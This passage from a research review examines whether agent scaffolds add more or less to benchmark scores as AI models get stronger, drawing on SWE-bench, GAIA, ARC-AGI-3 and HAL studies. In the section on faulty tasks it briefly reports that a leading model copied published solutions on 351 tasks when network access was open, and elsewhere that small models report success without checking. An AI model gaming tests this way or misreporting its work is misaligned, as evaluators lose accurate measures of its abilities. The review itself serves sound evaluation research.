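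Other sources give lower scores for SWE-agent. *Satori-SWE* (2025) lists 58.2% with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces* (2026), which reproduces official leaderboard entries, lists 66.6% with Claude 4 Sonnet. With these scores, SWE-agent's two leads fall to 5.4 and 1.7 points, or 0.22 and 0.07 log-odds. The lead still shrinks with the stronger model, but it starts much smaller. SWE-bench also warns that the leaderboard covers everything from simple agent loops to systems that make several attempts and review them.

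### Does the spread between scaffolds narrow?

Guo and colleagues compare the range of scores a model achieves in different scaffolds. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored between 33.6% and 53.6% in six scaffolds, while Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 scored between 73.2% and 77.6% in three. The range narrowed from 20 to 4.4 percentage points, or from 0.83 to 0.24 in log-odds.

This comparison exaggerates the change. The lowest Claude 3.5 score is dated June 2024, while the survey's other entries that specify a version use one from October 2024, so the low score probably comes from an older model as well as an older scaffold. Without it, the range is 49.0% to 53.6%, about as narrow as the later one. The later range also mixes two models, with the 73.2% from Opus 4 and the other two scores from Opus 4.5. On Opus 4.5 alone, mini-SWE-agent and OpenHands were 0.8 points apart.

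An agent from the software company EPAM gives better evidence. Its developers kept improving it, so its lead over the Tools scaffold is closer to the gain from the best available technique. According to the entries in *Task-Efficient Agent Evaluation Using Cached Traces*, it scored 39.6% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in October 2024, 55.4% that December and 62.8% the following February, 13.8 points above Tools with the same model. By August 2025, it had reached 76.8% with Claude 4 Sonnet, only 4.4 points above Tools. This lead shrank too, from 0.56 to 0.23 in log-odds. The entries do not give the agent's budget, so part of the fall could again reflect a change in the number of attempts.

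### Repeated tests on issue repair

Leaderboard entries come from many teams, but developers sometimes rerun several models themselves. For the *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026), Alibaba's Qwen Team ran seven models in the same scaffolds, with a limit of 300 turns. The table shows SWE-agent's lead over mini-SWE-agent.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Pro | SWE-agent on SWE-bench Pro | Lead on SWE-bench Pro | Lead on SWE-bench Verified |
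|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 50.2% | 51.6% | 1.4 points | 0.4 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.0% | 50.5% | 7.5 points | 7.6 points |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 42.8% | 47.3% | 4.5 points | 2.4 points |
| GLM-4.7 | 39.4% | 45.1% | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| MiniMax-M2.1 | 39.1% | 40.8% | 1.7 points | 4.4 points |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 38.7% | 42.7% | 4.0 points | −0.5 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 32.4% | 46.0% | 13.6 points | 3.0 points |

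On both benchmarks, the stronger of the two Claude models gains less from the complex scaffold. Among the other models, gains don't consistently shrink or grow with strength. On SWE-bench Pro, DeepSeek-V3.2 looks like the weakest model and the one that gains the most, but both impressions come from the same low score with mini-SWE-agent. Its gain on SWE-bench Verified was unremarkable.

One comparison shows the opposite trend. *Confucius Code Agent* (2025) introduces a scaffold whose lead over SWE-agent on SWE-bench Pro grew from 2.8 points with Claude 4 Sonnet to 9.1 with the stronger Claude 4.5 Sonnet. The 9.1-point lead depends on a SWE-agent score of 43.6%, but the Qwen Team measured 50.5% for the same model and scaffold. Against that higher baseline, the new scaffold's 52.7% would be a lead of 2.2 points, and the growth would disappear. The two teams may have used different settings,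 so the discrepancy doesn't show which baseline is right, but it does show that one weak baseline run can reverse the trend.

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) tested three newer models on a corrected version of the benchmark with 642 tasks. Besides mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, it used Pi, which also has separate file tools.

| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Pi | OpenCode | Range in points | Range in log-odds |
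|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% | 7.5 | 0.72 |
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% | 0.9 | 0.27 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% | 1.7 | 0.57 |

In percentage points, the scaffold mattered far more to Inkling, the weakest model. Much of this difference is a ceiling effect, since Kimi K3's range across scaffolds is nearly as wide as Inkling's in log-odds. A more complex scaffold was not always better, since Inkling did worse in Pi than with a bare command line. Scaffolds also affected token use even when they hardly affected success, as they had for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in Pi and 2.6 million in mini-SWE-agent. A company could therefore have good reason to keep a scaffold that no longer raises the success rate, if it saves tokens.

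### Training on the test's kind of work

Hu and colleagues suspect that recent models need less help with issue repair because developers have trained them on it. The Qwen Team reports training Qwen3-Coder-Next this way. It created about 800,000 software tasks with automatic checks, and trained the model partly on records of agents working in six scaffolds, including SWE-agent, mini-SWE-agent and OpenHands. On SWE-bench Verified, the model scored 70.6%, 71.1% and 71.3% in those three. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored higher in two of them, but its scores varied by 7.6 points across the three.

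A small difference between scaffolds can therefore reflect training (absorption) rather than a strong model. The effect may also be narrow, since Qwen3-Coder-Next's scores in the same scaffolds ranged from 56.2% to 64.3% on a version of the benchmark with several programming languages. A forecaster who expects gains to shrink on all coding work because they shrank on SWE-bench Verified is assuming that developers will train future models as heavily on all other coding work.

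A model's familiarity with a scaffold could also explain some of the apparent thresholds. The Qwen Team found that training in one scaffold carried over only weakly to others. In a separate test of whether models write tool calls in the required format, GLM-4.7 succeeded every time in one scaffold and never in another, and GPT-5.2's success rate ranged from 14% to 84%. Some of the weaker models in Hu and colleagues' study may have gained little from OpenCode because they weren't familiar with its format, a problem that a little fine-tuning could fix.

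### Faulty tasks

Hu and colleagues drew their 300 issue-repair tasks from the original SWE-bench Pro. Dan and colleagues later repaired or removed 480 of its 731 tasks. Of these 480, 141 had tests that required something missing from the instructions, such as an exact name. No scaffold can supply that information, so such tasks shrink the measured differences between scaffolds. If a fifth of the sample were impossible for this reason, OpenCode's 2.67-point lead with Qwen3.7-Max would be 3.3 points on the remaining tasks.

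Grading faults do not necessarily cancel out when one scaffold's score is subtracted from another's. The old grading software could reject a correct repair if the agent had also updated a file that the tests used, and 44 runs by two models failed for this reason. A scaffold that encourages thorough work could lose more points this way than a simple one. Hu and colleagues did prevent one form of cheating by cutting off network access. Dan and colleagues had seen a leading model copy published solutions on 351 tasks when the network was open.

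Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page describes faults in the benchmark, such as tests that need network access and projects whose versions clash with their listed dependencies. Epoch AI runs only 484 of the 500 tasks, though it expects this to change scores very little. The benchmark has also become too easy to show whether gains from scaffolding grow or shrink as models get stronger. Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard put Claude Opus 5 at 97.0% with mini-SWE-agent in September 2026. A richer scaffold could add at most 3 points to that score, even if it might help the same model much more with writing a large program.

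## Assistant, science and game tasks: scaffold comparisons that disagree

Outside coding, researchers have compared scaffolds on web research, laboratory science, office files and puzzle games. Some conclude that the scaffold hardly matters, and others conclude that it matters most for the strongest model. Several of these studies include too few models to show a trend, and the result of the largest one depends on how the analyst treats a software fault.

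### A preregistered test on GAIA

GAIA is a set of 466 questions for general-purpose assistants that may require browsing the web, reading a file and combining several facts. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, ran five models in three scaffolds on 139 of these questions (53 from Level 1 and 86 from the harder Level 2), with three attempts at each. The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Before collecting any data, Starace registered the design and predictions, including that the first three models, the most capable, would be less sensitive to the scaffold than mid-tier ones.

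The simplest scaffold, ReAct, is a single loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. In planner–actor–rater, the model plays three roles. The planner writes a plan, the actor carries it out with tools, and the rater judges the answer. If the rater rejects the answer, the planner revises the plan. In plan-then-execute, the model writes a plan without using tools, and a fresh run of the same model then follows it.

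Starace measured sensitivity as the gap between a model's scores with its best and worst scaffolds. The table gives this gap in percentage points, first with all runs and then without the runs that the software fault cut short.

| Model | Level 1, all runs | Level 1, faulty runs removed | Level 2, all runs | Level 2, faulty runs removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 23.3 | 25.0 | 20.2 | 26.2 |
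| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.9 | 13.4 | 9.7 | 22.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.6 | 2.9 | 14.0 | 27.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.7 | 5.7 | 16.7 | 16.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3.8 | 3.8 | 5.8 | 5.8 |

After excluding the faulty runs, Starace concluded that the prediction held on Level 1 but failed on Level 2, where Opus had the largest gap. When all runs are included, Haiku has the largest gap at both levels.

### What the software fault changes

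The fault arose when Anthropic's server returned an error code that its published client software did not recognise. It ended 314 runs, all with Claude models in the two planning scaffolds. On Level 2, Opus lost 96 of its 516 runs in those scaffolds and none in ReAct.

Counting the lost runs as failures makes the planning scaffolds look worse than they are. Removing them is fair only if they would have succeeded as often as the runs that finished, and they probably would not have. The fault appeared after the software had cleared earlier web addresses from the model's context, so it may have affected long runs on hard questions more often. ReAct's average still includes all its attempts at those questions.

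The measured gain depends heavily on how lost runs are counted. Opus solved 55.8% of Level 2 with ReAct. With planner–actor–rater, it solved 69.8% if lost runs count as failures and 83.7% if they are excluded. If we make the middle assumption that lost runs would have succeeded as often as the same model's ReAct runs, the gap between the two scaffolds is about 23 points for both Opus and Haiku.

Starace also repeated the analysis on the 80 Level 2 questions that every model had finished at least once in every scaffold. Opus's gap was 13.7 points and Haiku's was 22.1. This check is inconclusive because it still counts the lost runs on those questions as failures.

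### Unequal tools and no reasoning mode

The preregistered plan was to give every scaffold the same tools, but ReAct had a web browser, while the planning scaffolds had a web search tool and a text editor. The search tool may therefore account for some of Opus's 28-point gap between ReAct and planner–actor–rater.

The two planning scaffolds had identical tools, so the comparison between them is cleaner. On Level 2, with faulty runs removed, the choice of scaffold changed Haiku's score by 26 points, Sonnet's by 4 and Opus's by 1. On Level 1, the differences were 25, 1 and 3 points. These results only partly fit the prediction. Haiku was by far the most sensitive Claude model at both levels, but Opus was no less sensitive than Sonnet on Level 1. Gemini is an exception among the strong models, since its Level 2 scores differed by 11 points between the two scaffolds.

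Starace had also planned to turn on the models' reasoning mode but left it off because its cost varied unpredictably in pilot runs. A model that reasons before it acts may already make a plan, so a scaffold that prompts it to plan could add less, much as "Let's think step by step" adds less to models trained to reason. The experiment doesn't measure how much of the planning scaffolds' advantage would remain with reasoning on.

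### A gap is not a gain

A large gap can mean that one scaffold helps a model or that another harms it. Comparing each planning scaffold with ReAct shows which is the case. These are the Level 2 results with every run counted.

| Model | ReAct score | Change with planner–actor–rater | Change with plan-then-execute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.4% | +11.2 points | −8.9 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52.3% | +9.7 points | +7.4 points |
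| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.8% | +14.0 points | +9.7 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 69.4% | +5.8 points | +16.7 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 76.4% | +1.6 points | +5.8 points |

Plan-then-execute harmed the weakest model, Haiku, and helped the other four, which is the pattern expected of an amplifying gain near its threshold. On Level 1, Haiku scored 45.9% with both ReAct and planner–actor–rater, but 22.6% with plan-then-execute. The 23-point gap between its best and worst scaffolds therefore measures the harm done by plan-then-execute, not how much good elicitation adds to a weak model.

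Starace also fitted a statistical model to both levels together and measured gains in log-odds. When all runs were included, planner–actor–rater added about 0.4 to Opus's log-odds, and no other model's gain clearly differed from Opus's. When faulty runs were excluded, it added 1.2 for Opus and significantly less for Haiku, Gemini and GPT-5.5. So the statistical evidence that this scaffold helps Opus more than weaker models depends on excluding the faulty runs.

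### Agents for scientific work

In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) found that the scaffold made almost no difference. They tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the open model GPT-OSS-120B in more than 25,000 runs across eight scientific domains. Each model ran in both ReAct and a scaffold with structured tool calls. Some tasks, such as running a molecular simulation, followed a known procedure, while others, such as identifying the ions in a solution, required the agent to form and test hypotheses.

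The researchers estimated each model's knowledge and reasoning ability in each domain from a separate set of questions. They then used these estimates, the task and the scaffold to predict which runs would succeed. Reasoning ability accounted for 41.4% of the variation that the predictions explained, the domain and breadth of the task for 30.1%, and the scaffold for 1.5%.

The share of variance that scaffolds explain depends on how much the scaffolds and models in a study differ. Here the models differed widely, by more than five standard units of reasoning ability in one domain, while both scaffolds were simple loops that gave the model tools. A planner, a rater or a better search tool might have made more difference. A small share can also hide a trend. If a scaffold added 10 points to the strongest model's score and took 10 from the weakest's, its average effect across the two would be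 zero. The 1.5% share therefore does not contradict Starace's large gaps, and it cannot show whether scaffold gains rise or fall with ability.

In another experiment, which bears more directly on the question, the researchers placed steps from an earlier successful run in the agent's conversation before it started. When the task was to predict a material's properties with machine learning, one or two steps were enough to raise performance above its usual level, and the agent could continue alone from there. On harder problems (chemical analysis, synthesis planning and identifying molecules from spectra), agents improved only when they received everything except the last step or two.

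### Scaffolds written by stronger models

*AI4AI at Test-Time* tested scaffolds that do much of the task themselves. A strong "builder" model wrote a scaffold to help a weaker "target" model answer questions about what characters in a story know, believe or want. The builder could practise on 5% of the questions, and the researchers then tested the scaffold on all of them.

The best scaffold raised GPT-5.4-mini's average accuracy over four benchmarks from 49% to 91%. Every combination of builder and working environment produced some improvement, though typically a smaller one. Much of the gain came from ordinary code that sorted questions by type, worked out parts of the answer and enforced the required format. On one benchmark, BigToM, builders found rules that could fully determine the answers. The remaining errors were mostly on the hardest questions, such as those about what one character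 thinks another believes about a third.

The researchers also built scaffolds for Gemini 3.5 Flash, which started from a higher score and gained less. This is consistent with scaffolds making up for what weaker models lack, but two models from different developers are too few to establish a trend, and the stronger one had less room to improve.

The experiment shows a clearer trend with the builder's reasoning effort. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote better scaffolds for the same target with each increase in effort.

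### Small models on a laptop

*Mingbird* (Wang and Huang, 2026) is a scaffold for open models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card. These models often stop before they have made the requested file, repeat one action until the budget runs out, or report success without checking. Mingbird runs its own checks on the working directory and prevents the model from finishing if they fail.

A comparison of Mingbird with three other open scaffolds used four models with 2 to 35 billion parameters and 18 tasks for each model. Scores included partial credit for incomplete work. Mingbird averaged 88.6%, while the others averaged 63.1%, 47.9% and 40.5%. With the 2-billion-parameter model, Mingbird scored 82.1% and the best of the others scored 27.1%.

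Wang and Huang leave open how the benefit changes with model size, but we can bound the change using their overall averages, which count each model equally. Across the three larger models, Mingbird must therefore have averaged about 91%, and the rival with the best overall score at least 75%. Mingbird's lead over that rival was at least 55 points with the smallest model and averaged at most 16 points with the three larger ones. If we treat the scores as success rates, the lead in log-odds also falls by at least half, from 2.5 or more to 1.2 or less.

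Some of this decline follows from the design. Wang and Huang built Mingbird for models with 1 to 9 billion parameters and included the 12- and 35-billion models as a check outside that range. The rivals' developers designed for large cloud models and Unix-style systems, whereas Mingbird's main platform is Windows. With the smallest model, 53 of the rivals' 54 runs stopped within two minutes, although the budget allowed at least 90 minutes. These early stops look more like what METR calls spurious failures than the limit of the model's ability.

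There is better evidence that the completion checks themselves help. On 18 tasks that played no part in Mingbird's design, switching off five of the six checks lowered the score by 15 points. Writing the same instruction into the task did not make up the difference. The test used too few settings to show whether the checks help larger models less.

### ARC-AGI-3 and GPT-6 Astra

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. The player has to discover by experiment what the controls do and what counts as winning. Players score well by finishing levels in few actions compared with people. The ARC Prize Foundation, the non-profit behind the benchmark, tests models in two scaffolds. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, reports both sets of results for OpenAI's September 2026 model.

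In the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote. The Provider Adapter also kept Astra's hidden reasoning between moves and used compaction, which condenses a long conversation so the model can continue. Astra's best score was 62.7% with the Standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter. These scores come from different reasoning-effort settings, so the table compares the scaffolds at equal settings.

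| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 points |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 points |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 points |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 points |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 points |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 points |

The difference between the scaffolds falls by more than half from low to maximum effort. It had to fall, because Astra scored close to 100% in the Provider Adapter at every setting and had little room to improve there. Converting the scores to log-odds doesn't solve this, because small differences near 100% become large ones. The gap between 98.6% and 99.9% is 2.7 in log-odds, but it could be noise, since ARC Prize bases each score on a single run.

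Astra is also only one model, so its results cannot show how the gain changes as models get stronger. The closest comparison is in OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which covers an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI found that the official scaffold discarded Sol's private reasoning after every move and deleted the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. Keeping the reasoning and using compaction raised Sol's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

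Sol therefore gained 25 points and Astra 36 at maximum effort. The gain also grew in log-odds, from 1.4 to 3.7, but shrank as a ratio, from 2.9 to 1.6. This is weak evidence that gains grow with model strength, because the two tests differed. OpenAI itself tested Sol, on the public games, while ARC Prize tested Astra on the semi-private games, and ARC Prize describes the public games as harder.

It is also debatable whether the Provider Adapter gives models extra help or only removes a handicap imposed by the Standard harness. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning in view, so a scaffold that deletes that reasoning handicaps them. ARC Prize defends the Standard harness as the same minimal interface for every developer's model, and believes a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. On OpenAI's account, much of Astra's 36-point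 gain comes from repairing a poor baseline, but the gain is real for a user who can only reach the model through a similarly bare interface.

Comparing scores across the two scaffolds can make progress between models look larger than it was. The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's figure came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness.

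### A scaffold for unfamiliar environments

In *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, Rodionov (2026) compared two models under the same scaffolds. The basic agent, built on OpenAI's Codex, could write files and run programs, and it used the same code and instructions in every kind of environment. A specialised agent for ARC-AGI-3 also sorted its records by level and attempt, had to keep a written theory of the game, and relied on a script to restart failed attempts. It received no extra rules or solutions. The table gives average scores on the 25 public games, with costs calculated from weighted token counts.

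| Model and reasoning effort | Basic agent | Specialised agent | Lead in points | Lead in log-odds | Cost relative to basic agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, high | 27.6% | 53.2% | 25.6 | 1.1 | 6.8 times |
| GPT-5.5, extra high | 50.5% | 71.1% | 20.7 | 0.9 | 4.0 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra high | 70.8% | 92.2% | 21.4 | 1.6 | 1.7 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum | 89.6% | 97.9% | 8.3 | 1.7 | 1.7 times |

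For the strongest combination, the specialised agent's lead is much smaller in points but larger in log-odds. The share of the shortfall from a perfect score that it removes also rises, from 35% to 79%. Rodionov did not give the agents equal budgets, so extra computation may explain some of the lead. But the extra cost fell sharply with the newer model, so it is hard to attribute the growth in log-odds to spending alone.

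The gains from a smaller change showed no clear trend with model strength. Rodionov replaced an instruction to continue until the task was complete with one to stop and report any difficulty. The script responded to these reports only by telling the agent to continue, without giving advice. At the lower reasoning effort, this change added 7.3 points for GPT-5.5 and 6.5 for Sol. At the higher effort, it added 1.9 and 1.4. On command-line tasks, the same change shifted scores by −1.5 to +2.3 points.

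Before some runs in a set of mazes, the agent worked through seven tutorials. This practice lowered GPT-5.5's scores by 2 to 9 points. It raised the scores of Sol, the newer model, by about 2 points at extra high effort but had mixed effects at maximum effort. These results fit the idea that elicitation gains grow as models get stronger, though the differences are small.

Rodionov's results also show how much one model's score can vary. At maximum effort on the public games, Sol scored 13.3% in the official scaffold, 38.3% with OpenAI's two settings, and 89.6% in Rodionov's basic agent. The experiments differed in other ways, including the information given to the model about the games and the number of actions allowed, but access to files and programs probably explains much of the increase. Strands Agents, an open-source software project, reports a similar jump for Claude Opus 5, from 30.16%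 on the leaderboard to 99.95% in the project's own scaffold. Outsiders can run only the public games, so the two Opus 5 figures probably come from different tasks.

High scores with hand-built scaffolds may not carry over to new games. The Decoder reports that Claude Opus 4.6 with one such scaffold scored 97.1% on a game the scaffold's designers knew, but 0% on one they didn't. Results from Rodionov's basic agent are therefore better evidence for forecasting what elicitation will add to unfamiliar work.

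### Does task difficulty explain the disagreement?

These designs differ in how much they can show about model strength.

| Study | Models in the same scaffolds | Result for stronger models | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starace | Five | Depends on the scaffold and the treatment of lost runs | Unequal tools |
| Ríos-García and colleagues | Three | Reports the scaffold's overall share | Two similar scaffolds |
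| *AI4AI at Test-Time* | Two targets | Smaller gain | Different developers and starting scores |
| Wang and Huang | Four | Smaller lead above 2 billion parameters | Scaffold designed for small models |
| ARC Prize | One | Cannot show a trend | Scores near 100% |
| Rodionov | Two, at two efforts each | Smaller in points, larger in log-odds | Unequal costs |

Starace's data cover the same models and scaffolds at both difficulty levels, so they allow a direct check of how difficulty affects the gain. The table shows the gain over ReAct from whichever planning scaffold worked better, counting every run.

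| Model | Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.0 points | +11.2 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | +6.9 points | +9.7 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −6.9 points | +14.0 points |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +5.7 points | +16.7 points |
| GPT-5.5 | +3.8 points | +5.8 points |

All five models gained more on the harder questions. This also holds in log-odds and with the faulty runs removed. A ceiling on Level 1 scores can't fully explain this, since Haiku solved only 46% of Level 1 with ReAct and still gained nothing there. The harder questions may have required more web searching, in which case the planning scaffolds' search tool would explain some of the difference.

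Differences in task difficulty can therefore reconcile some of the findings. Opus hardly needed a planner on Level 1 but benefited from one on Level 2, just as strong coding models gained little from OpenCode on issue repair and more on writing whole programs. The kind of help matters too. Mingbird's checks and the code written by builder models perform part of the task, so they can help a very weak model. A written plan helps only a model that can carry it out, which may be why plan-then-execute harmed Haiku on both levels.

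Neither explanation accounts for the difference between Gemini and GPT-5.5. They had fairly similar ReAct scores on Level 2, but plan-then-execute added 17 points for Gemini and 6 for GPT-5.5. Their developers may have trained them on different kinds of agent work, but testing that would require several models from each company, and Starace had only one from each.

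## Leaderboards and evaluators' own attempts to raise scores

Leaderboards cover far more models than most scaffold experiments, which helps when looking for a trend, but much of their data is observational. The people who submit results choose which model to pair with which scaffold. If better scaffolds tend to appear alongside newer models, it is hard to tell which raised the score. The most useful comparisons test the same model on the same tasks with more than one scaffold.

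### The Holistic Agent Leaderboard

Some of these comparisons come from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), led by researchers at Princeton University. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) reports 21,730 runs of nine models on nine benchmarks in coding, web browsing, science and customer service. Earlier research had tested four or more of these models in the same scaffold on only two of the nine benchmarks.

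HAL still has many gaps. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed a later version with 13 scaffolds and 54 models, counting each reasoning setting as a separate model. For the benchmarks with two scaffolds, their totals imply that 13 models ran in both on GAIA, but only two did on SWE-bench Verified Mini (50 coding tasks) and one on USACO (programming contest problems). Measuring a trend in scaffold gains requires several models that ran in both scaffolds, so SWE-bench Verified Mini and USACO can contribute almost nothing.

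Kapoor and colleagues also found in HAL's logs that a scaffold's score can mislead. They discarded one scaffold for the airline customer service benchmark because leaked data had made its results invalid. The prompt for AssistantBench, a set of web research tasks, included an instruction not to guess, so Claude Opus 4.1 sometimes gave no answer even after it had found the right information. They also found that higher reasoning effort lowered accuracy in most runs.

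### Large savings and mixed effects

In *Just a Wrapper?*, Gundlach, Brown and colleagues at MIT used HAL to estimate how much scaffolds matter. They compared 18 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and DeepSeek. Their baseline was HAL's general-purpose scaffold, in which the model takes every action by writing Python code. Most of the alternatives were designed for a single benchmark.

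In the best cases, switching to a specialist scaffold gave the same accuracy at about a hundredth of the cost. The researchers estimate that the price of a given level of performance falls about tenfold a year, so this saving equals roughly two years of model progress. Other specialist scaffolds raised accuracy only by using many more tokens. The researchers also warn that the results depend heavily on their baseline. Many of the alternatives would have looked far better if the baseline had been a scaffold without tools.

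On ScienceAgentBench, a set of data analysis tasks, a scaffold that lets the model debug its own code helped every model by a similar amount. On GAIA, switching from the general scaffold to one called Open Deep Research helped some models and harmed others. Only about 58% of model pairs kept the same order after the switch, compared with 50% expected by chance. Across HAL, mixed effects like this were about as common as uniform ones.

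Gundlach and colleagues say they have too little data over time to show whether scaffolds have improved or how much further they could improve. They suspect that scaffolds help expensive models more than cheap ones, which would mean the gain from elicitation is growing, but they say their data cannot show this. Claude Opus carried out and reviewed the data analysis under their direction, and they have published the code.

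The separate analysis by Hardy and colleagues supports some of these findings. They calculated how well two scaffolds agree on the ranking of models, where 1 means perfect agreement. Their average estimate was 0.33 for GAIA and 0.75 for SciCode, a scientific programming benchmark on which the MIT group also found stable rankings. The analyses differ on CORE-Bench Hard, which asks agents to reproduce the results of published research. Hardy and colleagues found the strongest agreement there, at 0.83. The MIT group found that the order of models tended to reverse between CORE-Agent, a specialist scaffold, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding scaffold. Hardy and colleagues' estimate combines 34 models in three scaffolds, so it can be high even if one pair of scaffolds disagrees.

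### Shares of variation

Researchers often summarise such data by estimating how much of the variation in scores comes from the model and how much from the scaffold. *MASEval* (Emde, Rubinstein and colleagues, 2026) did this in a small experiment that ran three models in three software frameworks on three benchmarks. The estimates from this and the other studies differ widely.

| Study | Models and scaffolds | Result |
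|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues | 18 models on HAL | Scaffolds explain more than models, after allowing for benchmark and cost |
| Hardy and colleagues | 54 models on HAL | Neither clearly explains more |
| Emde and colleagues | Three mid-priced models in three frameworks | Average range of 14.2 points across models and 12.4 across frameworks |
| Ríos-García and colleagues | Three models in two simple scaffolds | Scaffolds account for 1.5% of explained variation |

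As with the 1.5% figure, such shares depend on which models and scaffolds the researchers include, so these results can all be correct. Suppose a study tests two models with and without a scaffold that adds 10 points to each model's score. If the models score 60% and 65% without it, the scaffold accounts for 80% of the variation among the four scores, but if they score 20% and 65%, it accounts for about 5%, even though the gain is the same. Emde and colleagues chose models of similar price and expect that a wider range would have made the model matter more. The MIT group's adjustment for cost may have made the model matter less, because stronger models often cost more and the adjustment removes some of their advantage.

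This also makes it risky to infer a trend from changing shares. Hardy and colleagues note that current frontier models are often similar. If models on a leaderboard become more alike, the scaffold's share will rise even if no scaffold's gain changes.

When few scaffolds are tested, the estimated share of score variation due to the scaffold also depends on the statistical method. Hardy and colleagues tried five methods on GAIA and got estimates from 1.7% to 47.1%. Only two scaffolds were run on GAIA, so the variation across all possible scaffolds has to be estimated from a single difference. Even an unlimited number of tasks would raise the reliability of the model rankings by no more than about 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1, because the main uncertainty comes from having so few scaffolds.

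Scores also vary by chance. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on four scientific tasks in 432 configurations, varying the information, reasoning, checking instructions, time limit and model size. About 54% of the variation in scores among genuine attempts came from repeating the same configuration. A leaderboard with one run per entry cannot separate this noise from a real effect.

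### Interactions and model strength

A scaffold that helps some models and harms others has what statisticians call an interaction with the model. In a simplified version of the equation that Hardy and colleagues fitted, the log-odds of success for model m in scaffold s are

log-odds = M(m) + S(s) + I(m, s).

M is the model's general strength, S is the scaffold's average effect, and I is the extra effect of that particular pairing. The gain from replacing scaffold 1 with scaffold 2 is then

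gain(m) = S(2) − S(1) + I(m, 2) − I(m, 1).

The gain grows with model strength only if the difference between the two interaction terms tends to rise as M increases. Hardy and colleagues estimated how large the interactions are but assumed that they are unrelated to M, so their analysis cannot reveal such a trend. For example, gains of 0, 10 and 20 points for a weak, a middling and a strong model have the same average and spread as gains of 20, 10 and 0.

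Which framework suits a model best may have nothing to do with the model's overall strength. On a set of travel planning tasks, Emde and colleagues found that moving from the smolagents framework to LlamaIndex lowered Claude Haiku 4.5's score from 90.4% to 59.5% but raised GPT-5-mini's from 59.8% to 71.0%. The two models cost about the same. Smolagents required a tool call at every step, which led GPT-5-mini to keep sending clarification questions to the simulated user. After it reached the limit of five questions, it misread the error message and tried again up to 23 times. A small change to the framework might fix this.

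Wiedmann and colleagues systematically varied the settings, testing three sizes of Qwen3.5 with time limits of 5, 10 and 20 minutes. Extra time helped only when the agent had enough information about the task or a capable enough model to use it. We would expect this of an amplifying gain, although better instructions could partly replace a better model.

### METR's attempt with GPT-4

Evaluators can also measure elicitation gains by trying to raise scores themselves. In March 2024, METR published results from one such attempt, which tested GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo agents on 195 fairly easy tasks that it had not used while developing the agents. Each agent had a budget of 500,000 tokens per task, and scores had levelled off by the time agents reached that limit.

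In METR's basic scaffold, pretrained GPT-4 solved 5% of the tasks (±2 points), and the version that OpenAI released in June 2023 solved 30% (±6 points). METR then added tools for browsing, editing files and structured reasoning, and a reward model it had trained on 8,947 human ratings, which raised the score to 38% (±6 points). OpenAI's post-training therefore added about 2.1 to the log-odds of success, and METR's scaffolding added about 0.4.

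The 8-point gain from scaffolding was not statistically significant, but if we treat the two scores as independent, the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from zero to about 16 points. The scaffolding gain also started from a much higher baseline than the post-training gain. METR spent only a day or two improving the prompt for pretrained GPT-4, and a better prompt would probably have reduced the apparent effect of post-training.

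METR's results don't show whether scaffolding helped GPT-4 more than GPT-3.5 Turbo. METR describes the difference between the two models in its most elaborate scaffold as comparable to the 26 points it credits to OpenAI's post-training, which puts GPT-3.5 Turbo at roughly 12%. METR's improvements can therefore have added at most about 12 points to GPT-3.5 Turbo's score, compared with 8 for GPT-4, so either model could have gained more. METR had also put less effort into agents for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

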